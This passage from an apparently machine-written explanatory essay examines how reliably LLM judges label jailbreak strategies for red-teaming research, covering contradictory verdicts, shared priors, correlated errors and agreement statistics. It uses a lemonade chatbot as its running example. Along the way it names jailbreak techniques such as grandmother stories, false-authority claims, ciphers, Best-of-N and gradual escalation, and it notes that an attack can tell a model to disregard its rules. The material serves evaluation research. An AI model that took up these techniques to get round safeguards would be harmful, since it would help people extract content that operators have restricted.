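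There seem to be no published measurements of how the other two factors, the order of the taxonomy and the other attacks in the batch, affect strategy judges. Both effects would be easy to measure. The café owner could shuffle the list of strategies and label the same 200 attacks again. The owner could also put attack D, the story about an inspector, in one batch full of stories and another full of attacks involving inspectors, and see whether its label changes. This second effect matters for the judge that Song and colleagues use in training, because it labels all the turns of a conversation in one call. Their prompt tells it to judge each turn independently, but earlier turns may still influence its labels.

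### Contradictory triples

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other by breaking transitivity. For example, a judge may say that A and D use the same strategy, and that D and C do too, but that A and C use different ones. Of the eight possible patterns of answers about three attacks, the three with exactly one "different" are contradictory in this way.

Suppose three attacks really do share a strategy and the judge wrongly splits each pair 10% of the time, independently. The chance of exactly one "different" is

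$$3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 24.3\%.$$

A judge that is right about 90% of pairs therefore contradicts itself on almost a quarter of such triples. The judge makes at least one mistake in 27.1% of the triples, and the test detects all of these except the 2.8% with two or three mistakes.

It works much less well on attacks that differ. If the judge also makes false merges 10% of the time, the rates are:

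| The three attacks | Contradictory triples |
|---|---|
| All use one strategy | 24.3% |
| Two share a strategy, one differs | 16.3% |
| All use different strategies | 2.7% |

In a large collection with ten equally common strategies, most triples contain three different strategies, and the overall rate of contradictory triples would be about 6.6%. The same judge would contradict itself nearly four times as often on a collection of only grandmother stories. The rate also has to be compared with chance, since a judge that tossed a fair coin for each pair would contradict itself on 37.5% of triples. A judge that always answered "same" would produce no contradictory triples, and neither would any procedure that gives each attack one label and compares the labels, however bad the labels are.

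A hybrid such as D can also produce a contradiction without the judge making a mistake. Repeating the calls helps tell these cases apart, because contradictions due to chance tend to disappear on a second run, while those due to a hybrid tend to recur.

The evidence on language models comes from preferences, where the contradiction is a cycle in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles among answers by different models to the same instructions. They set the temperature to 0, showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, depending on which models were compared, and most often when the three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them in 21% to 23% of cases, close to the 25% expected from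 random verdicts. Position bias explains much of this, since the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts in over 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cases. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles when swapping the order changed none of the three verdicts.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the remaining cycles arise because the judge's unstated criteria create a pattern like rock, paper, scissors. The same cause should affect strategy judgments, and may well be stronger there. A judge of preference is at least meant to use a single scale from worse to better, while a judge of sameness can change what it compares from pair to pair. The percentages don't apply to strategy judgments, because a cycle and a contradiction about sameness are different events with different chance rates. Both judges are also several generations old.

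Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to position but produced more cycles, and allowing it to declare a tie made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025), a later paper on the same fault, also describes the gains from prompting as limited. The result on ties suggests that letting a strategy judge answer "partly" could make it less consistent, though a tie in quality and a partial overlap in technique may behave differently.

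### Attacks as reading matter

All of these judges read ordinary answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested harm judges on responses that attacks had elicited from four open models. The study collected 6,642 human labels on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance. Four specialized safety judges then classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. For some combinations of attack and victim model, their accuracy was barely above 50% or below it. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

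The mistakes also changed which attack looked best. Best-of-N, an attack that alters characters at random and retries up to thousands of times, gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

The near-chance scores come from an unusually hard test. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) Every harmless response in the test was therefore one that the other judge had misclassified. The four judges would surely have scored higher on an ordinary mixture with plenty of plain refusals.

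These accuracies give little evidence of how often a strategy judge would be right, because it reads the attack and not the response. It is more worrying that accuracy depends on the attack and the victim. Someone who checked a judge on neatly written grandmother stories couldn't assume it does as well on attacks full of scrambled words. Repeating the calls wouldn't reveal the difference, because a judge can misread the same scrambled text in the same way every time.

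An attack consists of instructions for a language model, and the strategy judge is also a language model, so it might follow them. A message that tells the café's chatbot to disregard its rules and reply in a certain format could make the judge drop its rubric or return an answer that the program can't read. Song and colleagues enclose the attack between markers and tell the judge that it is analysing an adversarial prompt. This probably helps, but no wording can rule the problem out. Tone alone can also mislead a judge of safety. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an earlier experiment in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

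The judge may also refuse to answer, because developers train models to avoid harmful requests and a strategy judge has to read thousands of them. The program therefore needs a rule for handling refusals. Counting a refusal as "different" creates false splits, while dropping the attack removes the most alarming intents and the bluntest strategies from the count. Providers can also suspend accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes commercial victim models partly because sending harmful queries for judgment often led to suspensions.

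Disguise causes the opposite error. If one customer puts the grandmother story into a cipher and another puts the inspector's demand into the same cipher, a judge that recognizes the cipher but can't read it will label both as encoding and count them as one strategy. It will probably do so every time, so repeating the comparison is unlikely to reveal the error. A better test is to have a person decode a few such attacks and see whether the judge changes its labels when it reads the plain version.

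### What the remedies can fix

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model choose its most probable next word at each step. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. At 0, Yagubyan's judges changed their answers less often but still did so sometimes, perhaps because small numerical differences between calls to a hosted model can change a close decision.

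A temperature of 0 also hides borderline cases. A judge that labels A and D "same" in 55% of runs at a higher temperature may well label them "same" every time at 0, which makes the pair look as settled as A and B. A sensible compromise is to use 0 for the published labels, so that others can reproduce them, and to judge a sample of pairs repeatedly at a higher temperature to find the borderline cases.

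Voting reduces random errors. With three independent calls and a 10% error rate, the majority is wrong

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of the time, and contradictory triples among attacks with one strategy fall from 24.3% to 7.9%. If the judge leans the wrong way, voting makes things worse. A judge that mistakes a hypothetical for role play in 90% of calls will do so in 97.2% of three-way votes. The essay study draws the same conclusion about its graders, that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate".

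In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 votes on average to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, and 15 for the noisiest pairs. With 11 votes per pair, comparing every pair among 200 attacks would take 218,900 calls instead of 19,900. Labelling each attack separately, also with 11 votes, would take 2,200. The majority of the judge's 50 votes may itself be wrong.

Judging each pair in both orders helps if the judge is good enough. For GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found 17% to 44% fewer cycles with both orders than with one order picked at random. GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with both, because averaging two verdicts that mostly reflect position gives a nearly random result. For a strategy judge, the number of pairs whose verdict changes after a swap is worth reporting separately, since these pairs are likely to include many of the hybrids.

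Song and colleagues address a different kind of error by requiring their judge to support each label with a quotation of at least 15 consecutive characters from the turn in question. A program searches the turn for the quotation and discards the label if the quotation isn't there. During training, this check removed between 0.7% and 1.7% of the reported strategies.

The check guards against invented evidence and shows a person which words a label is based on, but it does not show that the label is right. A judge could quote "my grandmother used to recite it" in support of fiction, role play or emotional pressure, and the program would accept all three. In Song and colleagues' worked example, one quotation supports two different strategies. The check also can't find a strategy the judge missed, because there is no quotation to search for. The 0.7% to 1.7% is therefore not an error rate. Some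 of the discarded labels may have been right but had a word miscopied in the quotation.

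## How the judge model's training shapes its categories

A judge can label attacks consistently and support each label with an accurate quotation, yet still sort them in a way that reflects its own assumptions more than the attacks themselves. In statistics, a *prior* is what someone believes before seeing the data. A strategy judge's prior is the set of categories, and the boundaries between them, that it has before reading the attacks. It comes partly from the judge model's training and partly from the prompt. Every judge needs a prior, because it can't recognize a technique without some idea of what techniques exist. But if the prior is too rigid, the judge will put a new strategy into an existing category, and the count of distinct strategies won't change.

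### Where the categories come from

The most visible source of a judge's categories is the list in its prompt. The seven strategies that Song and colleagues use in training divide the five lemonade attacks into three groups: fiction, authority and gradual escalation. *SoK* also has seven categories, but they divide the attacks differently. If a person wrote the attacks, they form two groups, with the stories and claims of authority under manipulative devices that people designed, and gradual escalation under attacks over several turns. If a judge follows either list faithfully, its count reflects how the list's writers see the subject.

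Examples have a similar effect when the judge may add categories of its own. GPT-4 could go beyond the 35 tactics that the WildTeaming researchers gave it, but those 35 probably set the breadth of the tactics it added. In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), the list starts empty and grows as the attacker works. A model compares two attempts from the system's log, then names and defines the technique that made one score higher. The model also receives the existing entries and instructions not to duplicate them, so early entries shape later ones. For example, a film scene would probably count as a duplicate if the list already contained "storytelling", but it might get its own entry if the list contained "bedtime story" instead.

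One published entry from this library is "Expert Testimony & User Experience Combo", which joins an expert's endorsement with praise from ordinary customers. Advertisers have long used both, and the judge's label suggests that its categories also come from names in its training data. Researchers have published papers on ciphers, pictures made of letters, rare languages and dozens of persuasion techniques, and a model trained on those papers will probably use the names in them. Techniques without a name are at a disadvantage, as are recent ones, since the training data of a judge from 2024 cannot include techniques that researchers first described in 2026.

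Nobody seems to have measured this effect in strategy judges, but a study of a different judging task offers weak evidence for it. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that writes research proposals, and had Claude Opus 4.8 compare its proposals with those from a version that could not look up papers. The restricted version cited fewer and older works, yet it scored 49.5% on average, where 50% means a tie. Ma and colleagues think the judge partly favoured these proposals because it knew the older work well, but they did not test that explanation separately.

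A judge's prior is most harmful when it leads the judge to put a new strategy in the nearest familiar category. Suppose attack F sends the lemonade chatbot a recipe with absurd quantities and asks it to correct the mistakes. None of the seven strategies clearly fits. A judge might call F a logical exploit or a manipulation of the output format, and either label would group it with older attacks and obscure its new strategy.

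The judge that Song and colleagues use in training can leave turns blank, but it gave almost every conversation at least one label. The seven categories may be broad enough to cover almost everything the attacker wrote. The judge may also assign a category to almost any turn, even when the fit is poor. It has many chances to do so, because a conversation counts as labeled if just one turn gets a label.

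Embedding models add a prior of their own when they shortlist 20 of the 397 Déjà Vu entries for Song and colleagues' judge and when they merge WildTeaming's tactics. Attack F would get 20 candidates however poorly they fit, and two techniques could be merged because GPT-4 described them in similar words. The shortlist, at least, is easy to check by running a sample of attacks with the full dictionary to see how many labels depend on it. The three definitions that Song and colleagues print average about 30 words, so all 397 would take about 12,000 words, which a current model can read in one prompt.

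### When attacker and judge are related

Language models write most of these attacks, and other language models judge them. If the two were trained on similar text, they may treat the same differences as important. An attacker asked for several strategies might write attacks framed as a documentary, a screenplay and a training course, and a related judge might count these as three strategies, although Bullwinkel and colleagues dismissed similar attacks as superficial variety. If a kind of attack is missing from both models' training text, the attacker is unlikely to write it, and the judge will give a familiar label to any example the attacker produces by accident, so neither model will detect the gap in the collection.

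The evidence that models share errors comes mostly from questions with known answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two choose the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. The subtraction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions anyway.

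Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. They caution that they measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and that their results are correlations. If the same bias affects strategy judges, a judge would too readily accept that attacks from a model similar to itself use distinct strategies.

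Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a statistical model fitted to these results, sharing a company raised agreement by 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. On a second leaderboard, with 349 mostly smaller models, the increases were 7 points for a shared company and 5 for the same difference in accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps less than one might hope, particularly among the best models.

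### What a panel of judges is worth

Researchers often use several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on pairs of responses for which a dataset says which is better. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

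independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the dataset's answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Among leading models in general, the correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and a small open one it was just 0.07.

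Mistakes in the dataset could explain part of this. Suppose 4% of its answers are wrong, and each leading judge makes independent mistakes on 4% of pairs. Each judge then matches the dataset about 92% of the time, but where the dataset is wrong, the judges are nearly always marked wrong together, so their errors have a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between a leading judge and a small judge that matches the dataset 66% of the time would be about 0.10. These error rates are invented, but they produce correlations fairly close to the measured pattern without any shared blind spot. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the dataset's answers at random and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they report this for the ten small judges, which make many more mistakes of their own.

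The problem would be worse with strategies, because a judge's "error" may only mean that it divides attacks differently from the person who wrote the reference labels. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) encountered this ambiguity in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, on a task closer to strategy labelling, where judges apply written criteria to essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On all seven datasets with graded scores, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For learners' essays, agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between the judges and the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

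One of the judges, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, but it shared errors with the language models. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. On six of the seven datasets, the models also scored the work lower than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. If so, the judges share an interpretation of the criteria that differs from the raters' interpretation.

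### Two models and two people

Ma and colleagues directly compared two models with two researchers at judging which of two research proposals was better, so the results bear on strategy judging only by analogy. The researchers ranked four proposals on each of ten topics by five criteria, such as novelty and clarity, and could declare ties. Their rankings gave 150 comparisons between the new system's proposals and those of three older systems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same comparisons.

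| Raters | Exact agreement | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The two models | 82.0% | 6.7% |
| The two people | 44.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the people | 63.7% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and the people | 65.0% | 7.3% |

Most of the gap between the models' 82% agreement and the people's 44% comes from one person's ties, so it isn't strong evidence that models share a prior. This annotator declared a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other three raters never went above 17%. If we leave out comparisons where only one of the two raters declared a tie, the models agreed on 92% and the people on 81%. With ten topics, the remaining difference could be chance.

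The annotator's ties reflect a view of how large a difference must be before it counts. People who judge attacks face the same choice when they decide how finely to divide strategies. Two models could agree 82% of the time simply because they use the same threshold, though they don't always do so, even when they come close on average. Over all 100 topics in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the new system to its closest rival on clarity 77% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 34% of the time.

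The study also shows how agreement between models can influence the categories themselves. To analyse the judges' explanations, Ma and colleagues used a model to help draw up a list of properties, such as originality and focus. They then revised the definitions until two model coders reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.90 for each property (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce). This makes a list easy to apply consistently. But because they revised the definitions to reach a high kappa, that kappa isn't evidence that the categories suit the material. The revisions could have just moved the definitions towards how both models already interpreted the words.

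### The same count from different groups

Two judges can also have very different priors and report the same number of strategies. Here are six new attacks on the lemonade chatbot, arranged by technique and by the feeling they appeal to:

| | Pity | Urgency | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 1 | 2 | |
| Claim of authority | 4 | | 3 |
| Gradual escalation | | 5 | 6 |

Attack 4, for example, comes from an inspector who will lose his job without the recipe. A judge trained on the jailbreak literature might sort by row, into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. One trained on the persuasion literature might sort by column, into {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}. Both sortings give three equally common strategies, so the plain count and the effective number are 3 in each case. But each judge separates every pair that the other groups together.

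The share of pairs on which the judges agree is not much help. Six attacks make 15 pairs, and both judges separate the same nine, so they agree on 60% of pairs without ever agreeing that two attacks are the same. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that both judges put together, $P_1$ and $P_2$ the numbers that each judge puts together, and $N$ the number of pairs in all. Then

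$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac12(P_1+P_2) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{P_1P_2}{N},$$

where $E$ is the value of $S$ that random groups of the same sizes would give on average. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. In the example, $S = 0$, $P_1 = P_2 = 3$ and $N = 15$, so $E = 0.6$ and

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{0 - 0.6}{3 - 0.6} = -0.25.$$

This is the lowest possible value for three groups of two. A random sorting into three pairs would produce it 8 times out of 15, so a real comparison needs many more than six attacks. The index shows that "three strategies" refers to different things in the two reports, but it can't show which judge is right. In this case, both groupings are reasonable.

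### Strategy labels as a training reward

A judge's prior has more influence when its labels feed into training. Song and colleagues reward their attacker for strategies that are rare in its group, which teaches it to spread its attacks over the seven categories. Once it uses all seven equally often, with one strategy per attack, the average reward is at its maximum of $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, and an eighth strategy cannot raise it.

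The reward can even penalize new strategies. Suppose a group contains eight successful attacks, one for each listed strategy plus attack F, the recipe with absurd quantities. If the judge gives F no label, F earns no strategy reward. If the judge labels F a logical exploit, two attacks share that label and earn 2 bits each, while the other six earn 3. The mean is 2.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so F gets a strategy advantage of −1.73. F, the only attack with a new strategy, then ties with the genuine logical exploit for the lowest strategy reward in the group. The separate reward for varied content could partly offset this penalty if F is worded unlike the others.

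Song and colleagues train CoFiBreak with GPT-4.1-mini applying the seven strategies, then evaluate it with GPT-4o-mini applying the 397 entries. This change protects against an attacker that has only learned which phrases make GPT-4.1-mini report a rare category, since those phrases are much less likely to get new labels from a different model using a different list. It also makes the comparison with the attacker SEMA more convincing. CoFiBreak starts from the same base model as SEMA, uses the same kind of success reward and trains on the same share of AdvBench, so its diversity rewards are the most likely reason its attacks get more distinct labels.

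It is less clear that the strategy labels made the attacks more varied. Song and colleagues removed one reward at a time and measured variety by embedding distance, which fell from 0.259 to 0.235 without the strategy reward and to 0.177 without the content reward. Counting the 397 labels in the same experiment would have shown how much the strategy reward adds to the number of strategies.

Changing the list and the judge does not remove a prior that both judges share. OpenAI trained both models, and if both classify attack F as a logical exploit or something close to it, the evaluation repeats the mistake made in training. Both lists are also fixed, so they cannot take in new strategies as they emerge. Song and colleagues suggest using an embedding model to regroup attacks during training, though this could make training unstable. New groups could then form, but attacks would again be grouped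 by embedding similarity.

### Testing for a prior

The most direct test is to plant attacks whose strategy the judge is unlikely to know. The café owner could write 20 versions of attack F, with different characters and wording, and mix them into the collection of 200. A judge that labels in its own words should give all 20 the same label and use it for no other attack. A pairwise judge should say that the 20 share a strategy with one another but with no other attack. The owner should also plant 20 attacks that share a familiar strategy, because a judge that fails to group those too has a more general problem. The test doesn't require harmful prompts, although a judge might treat harmful requests differently from requests about lemonade.

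Unfamiliar strategies are hard to invent because most ideas resemble something in print, and Attack F may well have a published name. An easier test is to delete an entry from the list. If the owner removes Role & Scene Manipulation and the judge moves the grandmother stories to Framing, Authority & Emotional Pressure, the judge is forcing attacks into the nearest category. The owner could also replace the names on the list with neutral codes and keep the definitions. If labels then change more than they do between two ordinary runs, they must have depended on what the judge associates with the names.

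A judge can pass the planting and deletion tests only if it can reject every entry on the list. Song and colleagues allow an empty answer, but this is ambiguous because the turn might use no technique or one missing from the list. It would be better to offer "no technique" and "none of these" as separate answers, and to ask for a one-sentence description whenever the judge chooses the second. Someone then has to sort the "none of these" attacks, by hand or with pairwise judgments.

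To test a whole taxonomy, researchers could have two or three unrelated models each write categories from the same sample of attacks and then label the full collection. The adjusted Rand index can measure how closely the resulting groupings agree, even if the category names differ. Each model should also do this twice. If the index is 0.8 between two runs of the same model but 0.3 between different models (invented figures), most of the disagreement comes from the models' priors rather than chance.

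A low index between models would show that the count depends heavily on the judge. A high index is harder to interpret, because models could agree just because their training is similar. The findings of Hossain and colleagues suggest that even models from different companies may not be independent. A leading model and a small open one should be a more independent pair, but the small model will also make more mistakes, which lower the index whatever its prior.

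### People have priors too

Much of this applies equally to human annotators. People wrote both lists of seven strategies, and the lists divide the same attacks differently. Red-teamers read the same papers that language models are trained on, so a panel of experts may tend to use the same strategy names as the models. Human labels also reflect the habits of the people who assign them, such as the annotator who declared so many ties and the raters who may have scored by unwritten conventions. A judge that disagrees with human labels is therefore not necessarily wrong.

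Human priors may still be easier to detect than models'. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another far more than people's did. If models' categories are also more alike, a researcher who uses two models as judges may not notice that a hard pair could be classified either way, because the models will agree where two human annotators would often disagree.

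A model's prior also affects far more studies than any one person's. GPT-4 found the tactics in WildTeaming's chat logs, GPT-4o labelled the attacks of Self-RedTeam, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini labelled those of CoFiBreak. All four models come from OpenAI. If they share a tendency, such as treating role play and hypotheticals as one technique, it skews all three sets of results in the same direction, and comparing the studies would not reveal it.

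## What agreement with human annotators shows

The obvious way to check a judge is to compare its labels with those of human annotators, although people can misjudge strategies too. Researchers usually report the percentage of pairs on which the two agree. That percentage is hard to interpret because most pairs in a varied collection use different strategies. A judge that never recognizes a shared strategy can still agree with people about nearly all pairs.

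Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs on which two raters agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own overall rate of "same" and "different" but handed out the answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

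Suppose people have labelled 1,000 pairs of attacks on the lemonade chatbot and called 50 of them "same". Two judges label the same pairs:

| Judge | "Same" pairs found | False merges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "different" | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Recognizes some shared strategies | 25 of 50 | 25 | 95% | 0.47 |

The judge that always answers "different" has a chance agreement of 0.95 as well, so its kappa is 0. The other judge answers "same" for 5% of pairs, as people do, so its chance agreement is $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$ and

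$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.47.$$

Even this judge is poor, although it agrees with the annotators 95% of the time. It misses half of the pairs that share a strategy, and half of its "same" verdicts are wrong.

Something similar happened in *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), which used three language models to judge whether a response was a failure. *AdversaBench* deliberately attacked a weak model, so failures made up 90% to 97% of each judge's verdicts. Any two judges agreed on 80% to 87% of responses, but kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11. The percentages imply that no two judges passed the same response, so they agreed only on failures. (The paper describes 45 responses, but its kappas fit a sample of 30.) Khandelwal reads the low kappa as a sign of lopsided data, not as proof that the judges were unrelated. That seems fair, because each judge passed only one to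 three responses, too few to show whether they would agree about passes.

When the verdicts are less lopsided, the same rate of agreement is much stronger evidence that the judges agree beyond chance. In *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that use outside tools, two judge models agreed on 85.0% of the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Each judge counted about a third of the attacks as successful, and kappa was 0.66.

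### Which pairs people should label

A random sample is a poor choice when few pairs share a strategy. If people label 100 random pairs from the 1,000 above, only about five will match, so each one the judge misses lowers its measured detection rate by about 20 percentage points.

The owner could instead have people check the pairs that the judge called "same". Half of the second judge's 50 are wrong, so people would soon notice its false merges. They would still find few of its false splits, because the 25 matching pairs it missed are among the 950 it called "different", and a random 100 of those would contain only two or three. To find more, the owner needs another source of likely matches, such as pairs that a different judge called "same" or pairs planted in the collection because they share a strategy. If the owner also records how likely each pair was to enter the sample, they can weight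 the results to represent the whole collection.

The choice of sample also changes kappa. A judge with a 10% false-merge rate and a 10% false-split rate has a kappa of 0.43 if 5% of the pairs share a strategy, and 0.80 if half of them do. Reporting only the 0.80 from a balanced sample makes the judge look much better than it would on a typical collection. Publishing the two error rates is more useful, because readers can calculate kappa from them for any mix of pairs. Error rates also depend on how difficult the pairs are, so the sample needs hybrids such as the inspector story as well as easy pairs of grandmother stories.

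### Human checks in studies of strategy diversity

Published counts of attack strategies rarely include a human check of the labels. Neither Tava's first study of narrowing attackers nor Tava's follow-up had one.

Such an audit would have been especially useful for one training run in the follow-up. During that run, the successful attacks became more evenly spread over the families of strategies that a program assigned. The sum of the squared family shares fell from 0.400 to 0.277, equivalent to going from 2.5 to 3.6 equally common families. Meanwhile, the mean embedding distance between attacks with the same family and intent fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Either the attacker used more strategies and wrote each one more uniformly, or it wrote similar attacks that the program spread over several families. Someone who read 50 attacks each from the start and end of the run could probably have told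 which explanation was right.

Liu and colleagues report GPT-4o's labels for Self-RedTeam in their main text without comparing them with human labels. Song and colleagues require their judge to quote its evidence, but a program rather than a person checks the quotations. *TreeTeaming* uses a small model as a consistency checker to decide whether an attack follows its planned strategy, but this doesn't show whether two planned strategies differ.

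*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) and a 2024 dataset of human-written multi-turn jailbreaks both label attacks by technique, so they are suitable for a proper test of a strategy judge. Running a judge on such a collection would at least show whether it can reproduce one group's labels.

### The nearest evidence

The closest comparison concerns persuasion between people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. GPT-5.1 decided separately whether each reply used *logos* (reasoning and evidence), *pathos* (emotion) and *ethos* (credibility). A reply could use all three, much as an attack can combine several techniques. Two members of the research team independently labelled 100 replies:

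| Raters | Items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 100 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 and one person | 100 | 0.570 |
| GPT-5.1 and the other person | 100 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | Full collection | 0.817 |

GPT-5.1 agreed with one annotator more than the two annotators agreed with each other, and with the other annotator less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs within the range of human variation. With 100 replies, each comparison involving a human has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the data can't support a much stronger conclusion. The agreement of 0.817 between the two models was measured on the full collection and isn't directly comparable, although it fits the evidence that models share errors.

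These kappas are probably also inflated. They are micro-averages, which usually means that the researchers pooled the decisions about all three techniques before calculating chance agreement. According to GPT-5.1's labels, about 97% of replies use logos, 42% pathos and 31% ethos. Two raters who guessed at random at these rates would nearly always agree about logos, and their pooled kappa would be about 0.34 instead of 0. Pooling could also inflate kappa for a list of attack strategies if some are common and most are rare, so a separate kappa for each strategy would be more informative.

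The two people agreed less when they had to choose a single label. They sorted the forum's original posts by whether the main claim was about a fact, a value or a policy, and reached a kappa of 0.450. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.454 with one person and 0.683 with the other. Posts often contain more than one kind of claim, so choosing the main one is hard in the same way as deciding whether the story about an inspector is mainly a story or mainly a claim of authority.

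*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label chatbot replies to users who had challenged an answer. One of the labels, "social strategy", records whether the reply accommodates the user, stays neutral or pushes back. On this label, the model agreed with an expert on 86.9% of 320 replies (kappa 0.72), and two experts agreed with each other on 89.0% of a subset of 100 (kappa 0.69).

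By this measure, the judge did about as well as a second expert. But across the whole study, the judge classified only 2.3% of replies as pushing back. If the sample of 320 had the same mix, it contained about seven such replies, too few for even a high kappa to show much about whether the judge recognizes them. A count of distinct strategies depends heavily on rare cases like these.

The same study also shows how much agreement can depend on the number of labels. Alnasser and colleagues had the judge label each reply by whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. The two experts gave the same label to 69 of 100 replies, and the judge matched only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). When the researchers merged the four labels into two, keeping the claim or dropping it, the judge matched 85.2% of the experts' shared labels.

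The 44.9% is surprisingly low, because replies on which two experts agree should be easier to judge, and the judge had matched the first expert on 70.9% of the full 320. Perhaps the subset was unusual, or perhaps the judge draws the line between "maintained" and "modified" differently from both experts. Either way, good agreement on two broad categories would not have guaranteed good agreement on four. Similarly, a judge that agrees with people about seven broad attack strategies could do badly with a list of 397.

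### What the agreement leaves open

Neither study tested whether the judge and the people would arrive at the same categories independently. Alnasser and colleagues gave the first expert the same codebook that they used to prompt the judge, so agreement shows that both can apply its definitions similarly. If the codebook puts emotional pressure and claims of authority under one heading, a careful judge and a careful person will agree perfectly in grouping the inspector with the customer whose father is dying, even though the two use different strategies.

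Researchers can test the categories themselves by asking people to sort the attacks into groups without a codebook. These groups will probably vary more from person to person than labels based on shared definitions. But if several people independently separate two techniques that the codebook merges, that is a reason to re-examine the codebook.

Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Chen and colleagues used people from their own team, who presumably knew what each definition was meant to cover and may have agreed more than outsiders would. Outsiders might also lack the knowledge needed to judge attacks. An annotator who has never seen a letter-shift cipher may take it for gibberish, and someone who reads attack E quickly may see only a friendly conversation about lemonade. Experienced red-teamers would recognize both, but they may rely on published names for techniques, as models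 do. Even they cannot tell from the text alone why a victim's refusal failed.

A judge can also agree with people about nearly every pair and still badly miscount the strategies. For example, a collection might contain 190 grandmother stories, which all use one strategy, and ten attacks that each use a different new one. People count 11 strategies, but a judge that recognizes all the stories and groups the other ten attacks as one miscellaneous strategy counts two. The judge is wrong about only 45 of the 19,900 pairs, so it agrees with people 99.8% of the time, and kappa is 0.99.

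These verdicts are perfectly consistent, so no rule for forming groups would recover the missing nine strategies. A researcher who wants to validate a count should therefore compare counts directly. Several people and the judge could each sort the same 40 attacks into groups. If the people find between six and nine groups and the judge finds three, a high kappa on pairs does little to validate the judge's count.

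### When more than one answer is reasonable

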